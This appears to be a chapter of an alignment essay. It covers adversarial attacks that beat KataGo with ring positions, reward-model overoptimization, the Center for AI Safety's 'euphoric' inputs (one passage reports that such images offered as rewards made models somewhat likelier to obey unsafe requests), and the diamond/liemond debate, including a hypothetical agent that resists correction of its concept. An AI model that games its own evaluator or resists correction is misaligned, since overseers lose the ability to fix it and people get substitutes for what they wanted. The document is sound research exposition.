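The adversary wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. Amateurs can easily see this danger once someone explains it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 percent for most of the game, and its estimate often dropped only one move before it lost the ring. A Go expert on the team learned the trick from the adversary's games and used it to win more than 90 percent of games against a KataGo program online, without computer assistance.

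KataGo's knowledge of Go is richer than an amateur's in nearly every way, but it misjudges rings of stones, which the amateur judges correctly. This mistake rarely hurts its play because rings are uncommon in normal games. A concept can therefore draw on an enormous number of features and still be unreliable wherever the training data didn't require it to be correct, so the number of features is a poor predictor of whether the concept will survive a search.

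Exploring more continuations made KataGo harder to beat, but the adversary still won 82 percent of 50 games at a million visits per move and 72 percent at ten million, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. More search helped even though KataGo was searching for the moves that its own network rated highest. Exploring further ahead eventually leads to positions where the ring has already been captured, and the network evaluates those correctly. An agent that searches for plans satisfying its care concept gets a similar benefit only if looking further ahead makes its mistakes about people easier to see.

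### How the defences fared

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small fraction of its practice games from positions with rings. This worked against the original adversary. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested this defence against new adversaries and tried two defences of their own.

One defence was to train an adversary against KataGo and then KataGo against the adversary, for nine rounds. The other was to replace KataGo's type of neural network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that the old type might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails on groups that form large rings.

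The table shows how new adversaries did against each defence. The 27 percent figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's summary of the work, and the others come from Tseng and colleagues.

| Defence | Defender's visits per move | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same version | 65,536 | 27% |
| Practice from ring positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
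| Nine rounds, final adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, adversary trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Same adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All the adversaries in the table used some version of the ring. To a person, the versions differ only slightly and are about equally easy to defend against, but a KataGo that had learned to handle one often failed against the next. The vision transformer had the same weakness, so the old type of network cannot be the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play training, in which a program mostly plays opponents that choose moves exactly as it does and so never exploit the errors they share.

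The defences did make attacks harder. The adversary that beat the nine-round version at 512 visits hardly ever won at 4,096, and further training didn't help. Across the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might protect a Go program fully. So far, they have shown only that the defences changed where the program fails.

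These networks date from 2022 to 2024, but KataGo's ordinary strength and this sort of weakness were both in the news in summer 2026. The world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, played a match against it in July with a two-stone head start. The Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报 reported in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) that Shin lost the first game heavily and won the second by four and a half points, though KataGo had only 20 seconds per move. 강 (2026) reported in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* that Shin also won the deciding game.

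A month later, the former world champion Ke Jie said on a livestream that people can beat the best Go programs by pretending to be hopeless at the game. The news site 凤凰网, in *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), quoted Ke as adding that this works even after giving the program nine stones. In ordinary play, the best human player needs a head start to win. Ke did not demonstrate the method under controlled conditions, but the claim is plausible because Wang's team had also won with a nine-stone handicap.

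The KataGo case is the most discouraging one in this section for anyone who hopes that richness removes the point of failure. Go has exact rules, at most a few hundred possible moves per turn, and a clear winner in every training game. A concept of human welfare has none of these advantages. On the other hand, Go programs learn almost entirely from playing themselves, while a language model learns from the writing of a huge number of people, so its concepts might have fewer gaps of this kind. The adversary was also a separate program trained to beat KataGo. An agent searching for good outcomes might find gaps in its own concepts by accident, but it would not necessarily be aiming for them.

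### Correcting the concept while the search goes on

Fixed attacks were easy to defend against in Go, and the face generator's discriminator kept working because it kept learning. Developers of language models do something similar when they pause optimization to collect people's judgments of the new answers and retrain the reward model.

Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning formula to estimate what this is worth. If developers cover a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a fresh reward model for each, the formula becomes

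d × (α − β × log d + β × log k).

With k rounds, the retraining adds β × d × log k to the true reward at distance d, so going from one round to ten adds as much as going from ten to a hundred. The distance at which the true reward peaks also grows in proportion to k, so with enough rounds the true reward would never have to start falling.

That conclusion depends on the strong assumptions that α and β are the same in every round and that the distances of the rounds add up. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to break down when the rounds became too short. The conclusion is also calculated rather than measured. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that retraining on fresh human feedback slows the decline in practice, but each further round gains less.

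A richer concept helps even when nobody keeps correcting it. Gao's larger reward models tolerated more optimization than the small ones, although nobody updated any of them during the run. Correction and richness seem to help independently, and combining them is probably better than either alone. A richer concept lets the search go further before the next correction, and each correction may also improve it more. KataGo is an example of a system that learns too little from its corrections, since it had trouble applying what it learned from one ring to the next.

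How well correction works also depends on its speed and its source. The FAR.AI essay warns that a system in training may find and exploit errors in a reward model faster than people can fix them, or may learn to mislead people instead. Go programs can play millions of games and score each one automatically by the rules, but people have to judge for themselves whether a plan is good for them, and the flaws may be hardest to see in the plans that most need checking.

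## Inputs optimized to be what a language model prefers

In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), Richard Ren and colleagues searched for inputs that language models prefer, not just recognize. The researchers call the most preferred inputs they found "euphorics", or "AI drugs", and the least preferred "dysphorics".

These names reflect Ren and colleagues' view that language models have "functional wellbeing", meaning that they behave as though some experiences are good for them and others bad, whether or not they are conscious. The searches require only that a model choose between two options consistently enough for some options to keep winning, so they do not depend on this view.

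### One question, A or B

In the basic measurement, a model must choose between two experiences, answering only A or B. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026), a philosophical critique of this kind of research, quotes the question: "Which one of these experiences made you more happy / less sad?" Some experiences were transcripts of conversations, formatted as if the model had taken part in them, and others were images or audio clips.

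Ren and colleagues turned the answers into a scale by fitting two numbers to each experience, an average value μ and a spread σ. The statistical model treats each comparison as two random draws, one for each experience, and assumes that the higher draw wins. If the draws are independent and normally distributed, the chance of choosing A over B is

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal draw falls below z. Suppose A's average is one point higher than B's. If both spreads are 0.5, the language model should choose A about 92 percent of the time. If both are 1, it should do so about 76 percent of the time.

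A separate technique locates a zero point between good and bad experiences. On the resulting scale, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored +2.30 for conversations in which a user shares good personal news, −1.34 for conversations with a user in crisis, and −1.63 for attempts to talk the model out of its safety rules.

The researchers search for a euphoric by rewarding candidates for winning such comparisons, without specifying what sort of thing should win. Ren told Fortune magazine that winning was the only thing they optimized for (Gioino, 2026, *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks*).

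### A list of pleasant things

For text, Ren and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train one language model to write passages, rewarding it according to how the passages fared when the model under study compared them with other options. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which tests whether AI systems will build the method in reverse, describes a store of comparison items that updates itself during the search. This keeps the search escalating, presumably because each new passage has to beat stronger alternatives.

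The passage the search found for Qwen 2.5 72B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, lists sunlight through leaves, children's laughter, just-baked bread, soft grass under bare feet, a loved one's hand and a warm cup of tea. It ends with a run of words such as "safe", "loved" and "content". It reads more like an inventory of what people mention when they describe a good afternoon than an account of one. The search seems to have concentrated cues, much as the striped rod did for gull chicks, but each cue here is familiar.

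The Center for AI Safety reports that models chose a passage optimized to match their preferences over saving a human life, in settings it calls contrived. Its newsletter also reports that models preferred a cozy afternoon to curing cancer, and rated dysphorics (inputs optimized to be what a model disprefers) as worse than large-scale nuclear war.

These rankings are alarming if they show what a model would do when it could actually bring about one of the outcomes, but they may not show that. Someone asked which of two things made them happier might truthfully name an afternoon with friends over the news of a medical breakthrough, and still give up the afternoon to bring the breakthrough about. The comparisons were also hypothetical, so a model gave up nothing by choosing the afternoon. But an agent that really ranked outcomes this way would be dangerous, because it would hugely overrate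 its favourite outcome, even though a person would recognize that outcome as good.

The passage also describes bodily pleasures that a language model cannot have, such as the feel of grass underfoot. This suggests that the preference follows what human writing treats as pleasant and has little to do with the model's own situation. The dysphoric passage for another model, Llama 3.3 70B, suggests the opposite because it describes an AI trapped in an endless loop of contradictory prompts, but two passages from two models are too little evidence to settle the question.

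### Noise that models describe as kittens

The second search directly adjusted the pixels of a 256 by 256 image, nearly 200,000 numbers in all. It followed the gradient, like the earlier searches for the image a classifier scores highest as a fox, but it raised the model's preference for the image instead. This requires access to the model's weights, so the method works on open models, but only the developers of the leading commercial models can run it on those.

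*AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a walk-through of the paper, gives the figures for Qwen 2.5 VL 72B, a version of the model that accepts images. The search started from random noise, which scored about −2. The score passed that of the best natural image around step 75 and levelled off near +4.5 well before the search ended at step 500.

The winning images look like colourful static to people. But when Ren and colleagues asked models what the images showed, the models described kittens, baby pandas, hearts, a smiling woman holding a laughing baby, and a garden with deer and a rainbow. They described distorted faces, blood and crawling ants in the dysphoric images.

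The researchers also had a model rank 30 images together with 644 text descriptions. The euphoric images ranked above 97 to 100 percent of the descriptions, including "cancer is cured" and "world hunger ends". Dysphoric images ranked below 99 percent of the descriptions.

A partial explanation may be that the model mistakes the noise for a kitten and prefers the noise because it prefers kittens. The flaw would then be in recognition, and the preference itself would be as reasonable as a person's liking for kittens. But the model prefers the optimized images even to the best natural picture available, so they must either suggest pleasant things more strongly than photographs do or affect the choice in some other way that does not appear in the model's descriptions.

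An image made for one model had little or no effect on another. The images seem to exploit details of a single network, since exaggerating features that every model uses to recognize kittens should have worked more widely. Anyone who wanted to influence a particular model this way would therefore have to run a new search against it.

### Inputs that match no words

Soft prompts are the third search space. A language model converts each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers before processing it. Ordinary text can produce only the lists that correspond to the model's vocabulary. In a soft prompt, the search sets the numbers freely, so the lists can fall between those for real words or far from all of them. The search can also use gradients to adjust the numbers, as it can with pixels.

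The Center for AI Safety's summary lists soft prompts as one of the three forms of euphoric but gives no examples or scores for them. A soft prompt has no wording to quote, so a researcher who wanted to know what it stood for would have to ask the model, as with the images. Soft prompts are also the least like anything an agent could encounter or bring about in the world, because someone has to bypass the model's ordinary input to insert them.

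### Why one winner is readable and the other is not

Both searches rewarded candidates for winning the same sort of comparison, but the text search produced a pleasant afternoon and the image search produced static. The most likely reason is that the two searches could easily reach different kinds of results. A language model wrote the candidate passages, and language models mostly write fluent prose. According to a caption in *AI Wellbeing*, the idyllic scene was also the result under "a feasibility constraint", which presumably excluded impossible or incoherent scenarios. Nothing similar kept the images realistic. The generators in the monkey experiments also influenced the results. When a neuron preferred a curve, the realistic generator produced a bird.

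The comparison is imperfect, however, because the image search may have been more powerful. Reinforcement learning uses one score for each finished passage, while a gradient shows how to improve every pixel at once. An equally powerful text search with no constraint might have produced gibberish, and an image search restricted to realistic pictures might have produced a kitten that scored almost as high as the static.

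Either way, what the winning input looks like is an unreliable guide to the preference behind it. People would conclude that the model's tastes are much like ours if they saw only the passage about the afternoon, or completely alien if they saw only the static. The text result is probably more relevant to an AI that compares plans described in words, but it is more reassuring about what the winner looks like than about what the AI would sacrifice for it.

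### What the choices measure

Ren and colleagues argue that the searches found images that affect something more general than a model's tendency to answer A or B. Although the searches optimized only for that forced choice, *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* reports that models' ratings of their own happiness also rose, from 5.3 to 6.5 on a seven-point scale, and that their free writing became more positive. The share of positive experiences in a standard set of conversations rose from 79.3 to 96.3 percent. Scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming hardly changed, so the images had not just confused the models.

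This is a sensible check for overoptimization. If the search had found a quirk in how models answer A-or-B questions, the other measures should not have changed. But all the measures depend on the same network processing the same image. A model that mistakes static for a laughing baby will choose the static, rate it highly and write cheerfully about it. The agreement between measures is therefore stronger evidence against a quirk in how models answer A-or-B questions than against a flaw in the model's vision.

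Williams accepts that the choices are coherent but doubts that they reveal states that work like pleasure or pain. They could equally reflect a preference without pleasure, or a judgment about which thing is more valuable. They could also be role-play. The question is worded as if the model had been happy or sad, which may prompt it to answer as a character who was. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, raised the same possibility when Gioino interviewed him, and Ren and colleagues acknowledge that training may have taught models to produce these responses.

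Williams also distinguishes a scale that summarizes choices from a mechanism that causes them. A utility function can describe anyone whose choices are consistent enough, whatever process produces them. In twelve open models, Ren and colleagues found that a simple readout of internal activity predicted choices with 82.9 percent accuracy, compared with 84.6 percent for the fitted scale. But they didn't alter that activity to see whether the choices changed. Williams points to later work by Gilg and colleagues, who altered such activity and could push one model towards a task it would otherwise have rejected. The same method had no effect on a larger model.

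A related experiment suggests that the choices may be judgments about the options. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) had models read about visits to two meaningless "zones". While a model processed the visits to one zone, Berg and Kaiser added a pattern associated with pleasant or unpleasant text to its internal activity. In five of seven models, this shifted the later choice between the zones in the expected direction, even though the words were identical. The shift was about as large when the visitor was someone called Maya as when it was the model itself, so the models seem to have learned that a zone was good rather than that they had felt good there.

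If the forced choices work the same way, the word "drug" is misleading, but the experiments are more relevant to care, because an agent's care for people also rests on judgments about things outside itself. The searches would then have found inputs that such judgments badly overrate. If the model is role-playing, the result would be less stable, since a different character might prefer different inputs, but it could still do harm, because a model that acts out a preference still acts on it. However, the choices were about what the model was shown, and none of the searches optimized how people are treated.

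Ren's team does not recommend maximizing what AIs prefer. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter warns that doing so blindly is unlikely to produce outcomes people want. The paper's example is an AI made so positive that it responds cheerfully to human suffering. The researchers also caution against further work on dysphorics without broad support from the research community, in case the models have experiences that matter morally.

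### Coming back for more

In another test, a model repeatedly chose among four options without being told what they led to. One option showed it a euphoric image, one a pleasant natural image, one an unpleasant natural image and one a dysphoric image. The model had to try each option once in the first four rounds and could then choose freely.

*AI “Euphorics” Experiments* reports that, over 100 rounds, Qwen 2.5 VL 32B chose the euphoric option 61 percent of the time, Qwen 3 VL 32B 78 percent and Qwen 2.5 VL 72B 82 percent. Random choice would give 25 percent. The larger Qwen 2.5 model chose the euphoric option more often than the smaller one, so its size didn't protect it, although it may just have been better at remembering which option led where.

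The Center's newsletter calls this "drug-seeking behavior". Williams objects that a painkiller or a drug acts directly on an internal state, whereas these options only showed pictures to the model. He suggests that the euphorics are "more like superstimuli". That seems right, and it makes the result easier to compare with the beetles and the candy bars. The models found something they preferred to any natural picture on offer and returned to it.

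Returning to the image is more than passive responsiveness, but it involves far less optimization than the search that made the image. The researchers' program had already improved the image through 500 rounds of adjustments. The model compared four options and, like a shopper who always buys the same candy bar, could not refine the image further or make a stronger one.

Returning to a favourite input can still multiply the harm. Suppose again that one input in a million is a fake that scores higher than anything genuine. An agent that reacts to a thousand inputs as they arrive will meet 0.001 fakes on average. Another agent tries a hundred inputs and then repeats its favourite 900 times. It has only about one chance in ten thousand of finding a fake, but if it does, it will choose that fake 900 more times. It averages about 0.09 encounters with a fake, 90 times as many as the first agent,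 although it tries only a tenth as many different inputs. Fakes were much more common in the test with four options, because the researchers had made one of the four a fake.

A model's strong preference for a stimulus also gives leverage over the model to anyone who can supply it. When Ren and colleagues offered euphoric images as a reward for carrying out unsafe requests, models complied somewhat more often. The increase was usually under 10 percentage points and mostly under 5, so the models' safety training remained largely effective.

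### Whether models look for such inputs themselves

No published study appears to report a language model looking for optimized inputs unprompted. In the four-option test, the model had to choose an option in every round, and one of the four was a euphoric that someone else had made.

The closest evidence concerns steering, which changes a model's internal activity directly instead of through an input. Berg and Kaiser gave OLMo-2-32B, an open model, one tool that applied an unexplained "adjustment" to its next response and another that removed it. The model could learn what the adjustment did only by trying it and reading its own output. Before giving it the tools, they exposed the model to the adjustment, which was pleasant in some conversations and unpleasant in others.

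After exposure to the full pleasant adjustment, the model applied it to itself at the first opportunity in 13.5 percent of conversations. The rate was 10 percent when the exposure had involved no steering, and the difference could be chance. The model was much more active in removing the unpleasant adjustment, which it did on about 35 percent of turns at full strength and 21 percent at half strength, compared with about 7 percent for adjustments in random directions.

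An agent with this pattern would avoid what it dislikes but have little inclination to seek out a superstimulus. However, this evidence comes from one model, which is fairly weak by current standards. Berg and Kaiser also describe an experiment in which two Qwen models could choose among many such adjustments. The models usually didn't use them during tasks, but sometimes did after a simulated user had repeatedly rejected their work. In *The Pain Axis* (2026), models under a pain-related adjustment could press a button for relief, but they had to press one of the buttons after every message, so they weren't pressing on their own initiative.

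All of these tools came ready-made. To find a euphoric itself, a model would have to generate candidates, score them against its own preferences and keep improving the best. An agent that can write and run software could do this with a short program, at least if it had access to a copy of itself. None of these experiments gave a model the means to do this and let it decide whether to use them.

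## Whether an agent would optimize against its own concept

An agent that could search for whatever its own concept rates highest would not necessarily do so. Around the end of 2022, people working on AI safety argued at length about whether it would, mostly using the example of an AI that cares about diamonds. Diamonds are much easier to define than human welfare, so if caring about them could still go wrong under search, the failure could not be due only to a vague goal.

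### The planner as the adversary

Safety researchers often want an AI's values to hold up against an adversary, even when nobody is attacking the system. In an online discussion, one participant asked where the attack was supposed to come from, and another answered that it would be from the part of the agent that makes plans.

The answer described an agent built from three neural networks. One suggests actions, another predicts their outcomes, and the third, the value network, estimates how good each predicted outcome is. A search procedure uses all three to evaluate many possible courses of action, and the agent acts on the one with the highest estimated value.

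Suppose the value network gives good outcomes an 8 or a 9 but, because of a flaw, gives one strange and terrible outcome a 50. Nothing in the search distinguishes a mistaken 50 from a correct one, so if the search finds that outcome, the agent will aim for it. A better planner is more likely to find it. *The Hammer and the Nuke* states this view in general terms, treating alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue what people intend, as a robustness problem in which the adversary is the AI itself.

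The participant who gave this answer made an exception for language models, which at the time mostly predicted text and had no planner. That exception applies less now that companies also train language models to carry out long tasks. Such a model may compare several plans before acting, though usually in words rather than by running a search against a separate value network.

### Diamonds and liemonds

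The same participant invented "liemonds" to show that an agent could go wrong without doing anything it would regard as cheating. A liemond is a fake that fits the agent's concept of a diamond but takes far fewer resources to make than a real one. The developers wanted an agent that values diamonds, but theirs values liemonds equally.

Suppose the agent has 1,000 units of energy, and a diamond takes 10 units to make while a liemond takes 1. It can make 100 diamonds or 1,000 liemonds, and the liemonds are ten times better by its own concept.

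Being careful doesn't stop an agent from optimizing against its own concept. In the original example, the agent can think about simulating other superintelligent systems, making diamonds or making liemonds. It rejects the simulation because a simulated system might manipulate it. It then chooses liemonds because they give it the most of what it values. The people who trained it are horrified, but the agent has no reason to think anything has gone wrong.

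In a similar example, developers want an agent to earn a million dollars, and it could go wrong in two ways. It could tamper with its own senses so that it seems to have the money. An agent that judges predicted futures by its present values will reject this plan because it can foresee that it won't have the money. The agent could also print a million dollars in counterfeit notes. If its concept of money includes good counterfeits, the predicted future contains what it values, so foresight gives it no reason to reject this plan.

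People can make such leaps too. Someone who cares about saving lives might decide that copying people's minds into a pleasant computer simulation would count, and start freezing heads so that the minds can be copied later. All their experience of saving lives involved living bodies with genes, so by the standard of natural selection this is a bizarre mistake. The person would probably say they had discovered what they cared about all along. An intelligent agent can easily extend a concept to something new, and it can be hard to say whether the extension is a mistake.

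### Caring about evaluations

In a series of essays in 2022, the first written with Garrett Baker, Alex Turner argued that the danger of a capable planner working against its own values comes from one way of building agents, which developers should avoid.

Turner calls this grader-optimization. One part of the system, the actor, proposes plans, and another, the grader, scores them, for example by estimating how many diamonds each would produce. A grader-optimizer is an actor whose main or only goal is a high score. It has a reason to look for plans that fool the grader, because they can score higher than any plan the grader judges accurately.

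The definition concerns what the trained agent is trying to achieve, not how developers trained it. A robot that gets a reward whenever it touches a diamond may come to care about diamonds rather than the reward. The grader can be a hypothetical judgment, such as how highly Albert Einstein would rate a plan after thinking about it for a while, and doesn't have to be a device that the agent could tamper with.

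Evaluating plans is not enough to make someone a grader-optimizer either. A person who thinks of five things to do with their brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is just planning a day out. They would be a grader-optimizer if their only goal in life were to find the plan they would rate as most fun.

Turner's main illustration is a mother whose son has been getting into trouble at school. She can give him one of two motives. A value-child would care about working hard and behaving well, whereas an evaluation-child would care about doing whatever his mother would evaluate as working hard and behaving well.

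At first, both versions of the boy do their homework. But the mother has a crush on the gym teacher and unknowingly rates plans slightly higher when they involve being near the teacher. As the evaluation-child comes to understand her better, he works a little less and spends more time around the gym. Once he is far more intelligent, he works out that writing certain strange symbols on a blackboard and tilting his head at 63 degrees would make his model of his mother return a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9, which is the kind of plan he is looking for. The value-child might notice the same quirk, but he has no use for it because writing on a blackboard is not hard work.

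Turner expects the evaluation-child's failure to recur with simpler goals, where the grader is meant to check whether an agent has petted dogs, planted flowers or moved a single strawberry. People know what it means to plant a flower, but a sufficiently clever plan could make them believe that the agent had planted one when it had not. Turner was about 95 percent confident that developers will not train a grader that is secure against an actor of the same intelligence, and about 90 percent confident that they will not do so even if the grader is reasonably smarter than the actor.

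### Why an agent would avoid fooling itself

The value-child also has to plan, and a planner can make mistakes in its own favour. Turner's answer depends on reflection, the ability to think about one's own thinking and decide what to think about next.

An agent that cares about diamonds could spend an hour working on better ways to make them, or examining plans from a hostile superintelligence that is very good at making bad plans look attractive. It can predict that examining the plans would probably lead it to carry out a bad one and end up with few diamonds. The agent chooses what to think about by the same standard as its other actions, so it works on making diamonds. It doesn't need a separate rule against self-deception, because caring about diamonds already gives it a reason to avoid deceiving itself.

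In Turner's picture of values, a liking for candy consists of thousands of small influences on a person's decisions. One makes them reach for candy when they see it, and another makes them plan to get some when they are hungry. Someone who lost a few of these influences would still like candy. The influences direct the person's planning, but the person doesn't plan how to make the influences as strong as possible. For example, someone who likes candy doesn't usually look for the thought that would make their mouth water most.

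A commenter on Turner's work explained the reasoning with an evaluator, Eval, meant to estimate some ideal standard, U. Suppose the agent considers the plan "score an enormous number of options with Eval and carry out the winner". Eval can predict that the winner would probably have a high Eval score and a low U, so it gives the plan a low rating. An agent that knew its errors had heavy tails, as in the earlier model, would rather search ten options than a million, even if the larger search took no extra resources.

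Turner doubts that people have any ideal standard behind their motives. On this view, a person's values are just the many influences that motivate them. This makes it harder to say what it would mean for an agent to fool itself. The agent can still be wrong about what a plan will lead to, but if there is no ideal standard behind its concept of a diamond, it is hard to see how it could be wrong about whether the result counts as one.

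### How far the reply goes

Turner concedes that a good concept would not protect an agent that chose the best-scoring of all possible plans. In one example, an agent with a human-like concept of diamonds rates each plan by how strongly its predicted results activate that concept. The winning plan would probably make non-diamond objects that activate the concept more strongly than diamonds do. Turner thinks the same would happen with a person's ordinary liking for candy. If that is right, the agent's safety depends mostly on its not running this kind of search.

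Turner accepts that an adversary who controlled what the value-child saw, and wanted him to work as little as possible, could search for and find inputs that fool him. The value-child can also make ordinary mistakes. A commenter imagined him reading a little popular neuroscience, concluding that brain surgery would make him more hardworking, and asking a friend to operate. Turner agreed that this could happen. He claims only that the value-child does not look for such mistakes, which should make the worst ones much rarer.

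The adversary may even be another part of the same agent. Turner gives the example of a person who wants luxury and so thinks of buying a golden laptop, on the grounds that the purchase would stimulate the economy and help people. The desire for luxury has in effect selected an argument that appeals to the person's altruism. This is motivated reasoning, which most people have engaged in. Turner expects it to disappear once an agent is intelligent enough for its motives to reach a settlement with one another. That is possible, but an AI that cares only slightly about humans would have many stronger motives, and a convenient idea of what humans need would make each of them easier to satisfy.

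Turner's own sketch of a planner shows how easily search can return. The agent starts with a plan to do nothing. It generates five possible changes, adopts one that increases the number of diamonds it predicts, and repeats this until it finds no further improvement. Each step is small, but the steps add up, as they did in XDream, the image search described earlier, which far outdid random sampling. The planner can avoid fake diamonds only through the changes it thinks of and its ability to predict which lines of thought are risky. Turner described the sketch as preliminary and said it leaves a lot out.

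### Whether the agent can see the mistake

How well the reply works depends on what the agent knows about liemonds and what it cares about.

Suppose first that the agent cares about real diamonds and knows its detector can be wrong. Turner's reply covers this agent well. A jeweller who wants real stones and has been fooled before tests any stone that looks too good for its price, and would never pay a forger to make a more convincing fake. The agent likewise has a reason to improve its tests and to distrust very high scores, though a fake that passes every test it knows can still fool it.

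*contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, a critique of Turner's proposal for training such an agent, doubts that training would produce a real care for diamonds. A reply asks why, if the agent did have a strong motive to obtain diamonds when its motives reached a settlement, it would accept a plan that doesn't lead to any actual diamonds. The obvious answer is that it wouldn't, provided it can tell such a plan from one that does.

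By contrast, an agent whose concept of diamonds includes liemonds correctly predicts that the plan will produce liemonds, and counts them as diamonds. When it reflects, it uses the same concept, so it finds nothing wrong. It might even resist correction, since removing liemonds from its concept would, as the agent sees it, reduce the number of diamonds in the future. Turner's argument that an agent avoids fooling itself doesn't apply, because by its own standard this agent has not fooled itself.

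Turner has a partial answer to this. When another researcher objected that an agent may be searching for differences between its own values and what people want, Turner compared the agent to a child who likes mocha and whose parent likes latte. The child orders mocha without searching for ways to differ from the parent. The comparison correctly shows that a difference in values need not involve an attack. But the parent can still order a latte, and the difference would matter much more if both had to drink what the child chose.

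A defender of Turner's view gave a better answer in the liemond discussion. A concept can point to something in the world instead of being a fixed list of features. People wanted gold long before they knew what it was made of, and when they learned that pyrite, a shiny yellow mineral, was something else, most of them stopped treating it as gold. An agent that cares about whatever its original examples of diamonds really were would have a reason to study them. If it found that liemonds have a different structure, it would conclude that it had been wrong to count them as diamonds, which would put it in the jeweller's position.

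Whether an agent would optimize against its own concept depends mainly on whether it cares about what its examples really were or about anything that meets its present standard. Two agents could differ on this even if they sorted every object in their training data identically. A rich concept makes the first kind of care possible, because an agent needs to know a good deal about the world before it can ask what diamonds really are. But a rich concept doesn't guarantee that kind of care, since a person can know how cubic zirconia differs from diamond and still be happy with the zirconia.

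### Finding a substitute without looking for a flaw

Counting liemonds as diamonds does no harm unless the agent makes or accepts a lot of them. The defender argued that it wouldn't, because training rewarded the agent for getting diamonds, so it learned steps that lead to them, such as studying geology or asking at jewellery shops. Making liemonds takes different steps, and training never gave the agent a reason to think of them. Each success with real diamonds would also strengthen the habits that produced it.

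An agent may not automatically look for flaws in its own concept. An agent that wants diamonds does not normally ask which strange object would score highest as a diamond. But it does have a reason to ask how to make diamonds with fewer resources, and if its concept of a diamond includes liemonds, the answer may be to make liemonds.

Suppose that one in a hundred of the cheap production methods an agent might try makes liemonds, and that these methods are cheaper than all the others. If the agent tries 200 methods, a small search for a capable planner, it has about an 87 percent chance of finding at least one that makes liemonds. It will then adopt such a method for its low cost, without examining its own concept. Turner's reply doesn't cover this case, because the agent is only looking for efficiency, which it values for good reasons.

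A substitute that is easier to produce is much less dangerous if the agent has the jeweller's attitude. The agent would test what the new method produces, find that it is a substitute, and go back to the old method. The combination is worrying when the agent's concept includes the substitute and the substitute is easier to produce. Either condition alone may do little harm.

The critic also thought that training might teach an agent where its concept is weak, even if nobody intended it to. In some designs, the part that chooses actions learns from the value network's scores. If those scores are slightly too high for blue diamonds, training reinforces actions that lead to blue diamonds more strongly. In a new place with a bucket of blue paint, the agent may well start painting diamonds blue. It doesn't need to inspect the value network to do this, because the part that chooses actions has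 already learned the same bias.

The defender replied that learning from a score is different from trying to predict and raise it. An agent that has never painted a diamond has never been rewarded for painting one. This probably describes some systems better than others. An agent that mostly repeats what worked in training may never try painting, while one that is good at inventing new ways to get what it values is more likely to try it. The defender's reply is therefore less convincing for inventive agents, and people want capable agents largely because they can invent new ways to do things.

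Correcting the value network after each such failure may not be enough. The critic imagined an agent that finds a new flaw in the network about every 100 steps of training and exploits it for 50 steps until human feedback fixes it. The feedback repairs the network but doesn't directly discourage the agent's habit of trying odd things, which is rewarded every time it leads to a new flaw. The defender expected the habit to die out anyway, because making diamonds is rewarded all the time. Nobody in the discussion had data on which effect is stronger, which presumably depends on how often the flaws turn up.

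### Whether restraint loses

Even if a restrained agent is possible, it might lose to an unrestrained one. An agent that considers more plans should find better ones, and companies will prefer the agent that gets better results. The critic argued similarly that anyone can make a planner safe by weakening it enough, but that the weakened planner can't do much.

Turner argues that scoring every possible plan is a poor way to get results. No real agent could do it, because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. An agent that tried would also have to defend its evaluator against the most misleading plans its own planner could produce, so one part of the system would be working against another. Expert planners instead use methods that have worked well for them and leave most possibilities unexamined, which Turner sees as part of their competence.

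In a related proposal, the agent draws plans from a model of sensible plans and chooses among them. The defender compared this to sampling 10,000 pictures from a face generator and keeping the five that a face classifier scores highest. The defender bet that all five would still be faces, even if the classifier had serious flaws. The critic agreed that limited selection can be safe, since a short search is unlikely to find a rare fake.

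The critic doubted that saving effort would reliably remove the dangerous plans. An agent that can't consider everything will miss some good plans and some bad ones, and there is no obvious reason why the ones it misses should be the fakes. Some methods also cover a huge range of plans without listing them. The critic's example is an agent that chooses each possible future h with probability

P(h) = exp(U(h)/T) / Σ exp(U(h′)/T),

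where U(h) is the value the agent assigns to that future, the sum runs over all possible futures h′, and T, the temperature, determines how strongly the agent favours high values. If the parts of the agent's model of the world are connected in a simple enough way, it can calculate these choices efficiently.

Suppose there are a million ordinary futures, each with a value of 1, and one fake with a value of 3. At a temperature of 1, the agent chooses the fake about seven times in a million. At a temperature of 0.1, it chooses the fake 99.8 percent of the time. The agent has the same values and considers the same futures in both cases. Someone who wanted the agent to perform better would be tempted to lower the temperature, and on most tasks that would probably work.

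The defender thought a real agent could not choose this way, because it would have to know the value of every future before sampling one. The critic's efficient method avoids this problem only for models with a convenient structure, and it isn't clear that a useful model of the world would have that structure. So both the claim that restrained planners must lose and the claim that efficiency will make planners restrained are unproven.

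The argument from competence also works better for some mistakes than for others. A company whose agent fools itself about profits will lose money, and an army whose agent fools itself about the enemy will lose battles, so competition should favour agents that avoid these mistakes. It doesn't similarly favour agents with an accurate concept of human welfare. An agent that satisfies its care for people with a substitute that takes few resources has more left for everything else, so it might even outcompete an agent that cares for real people.

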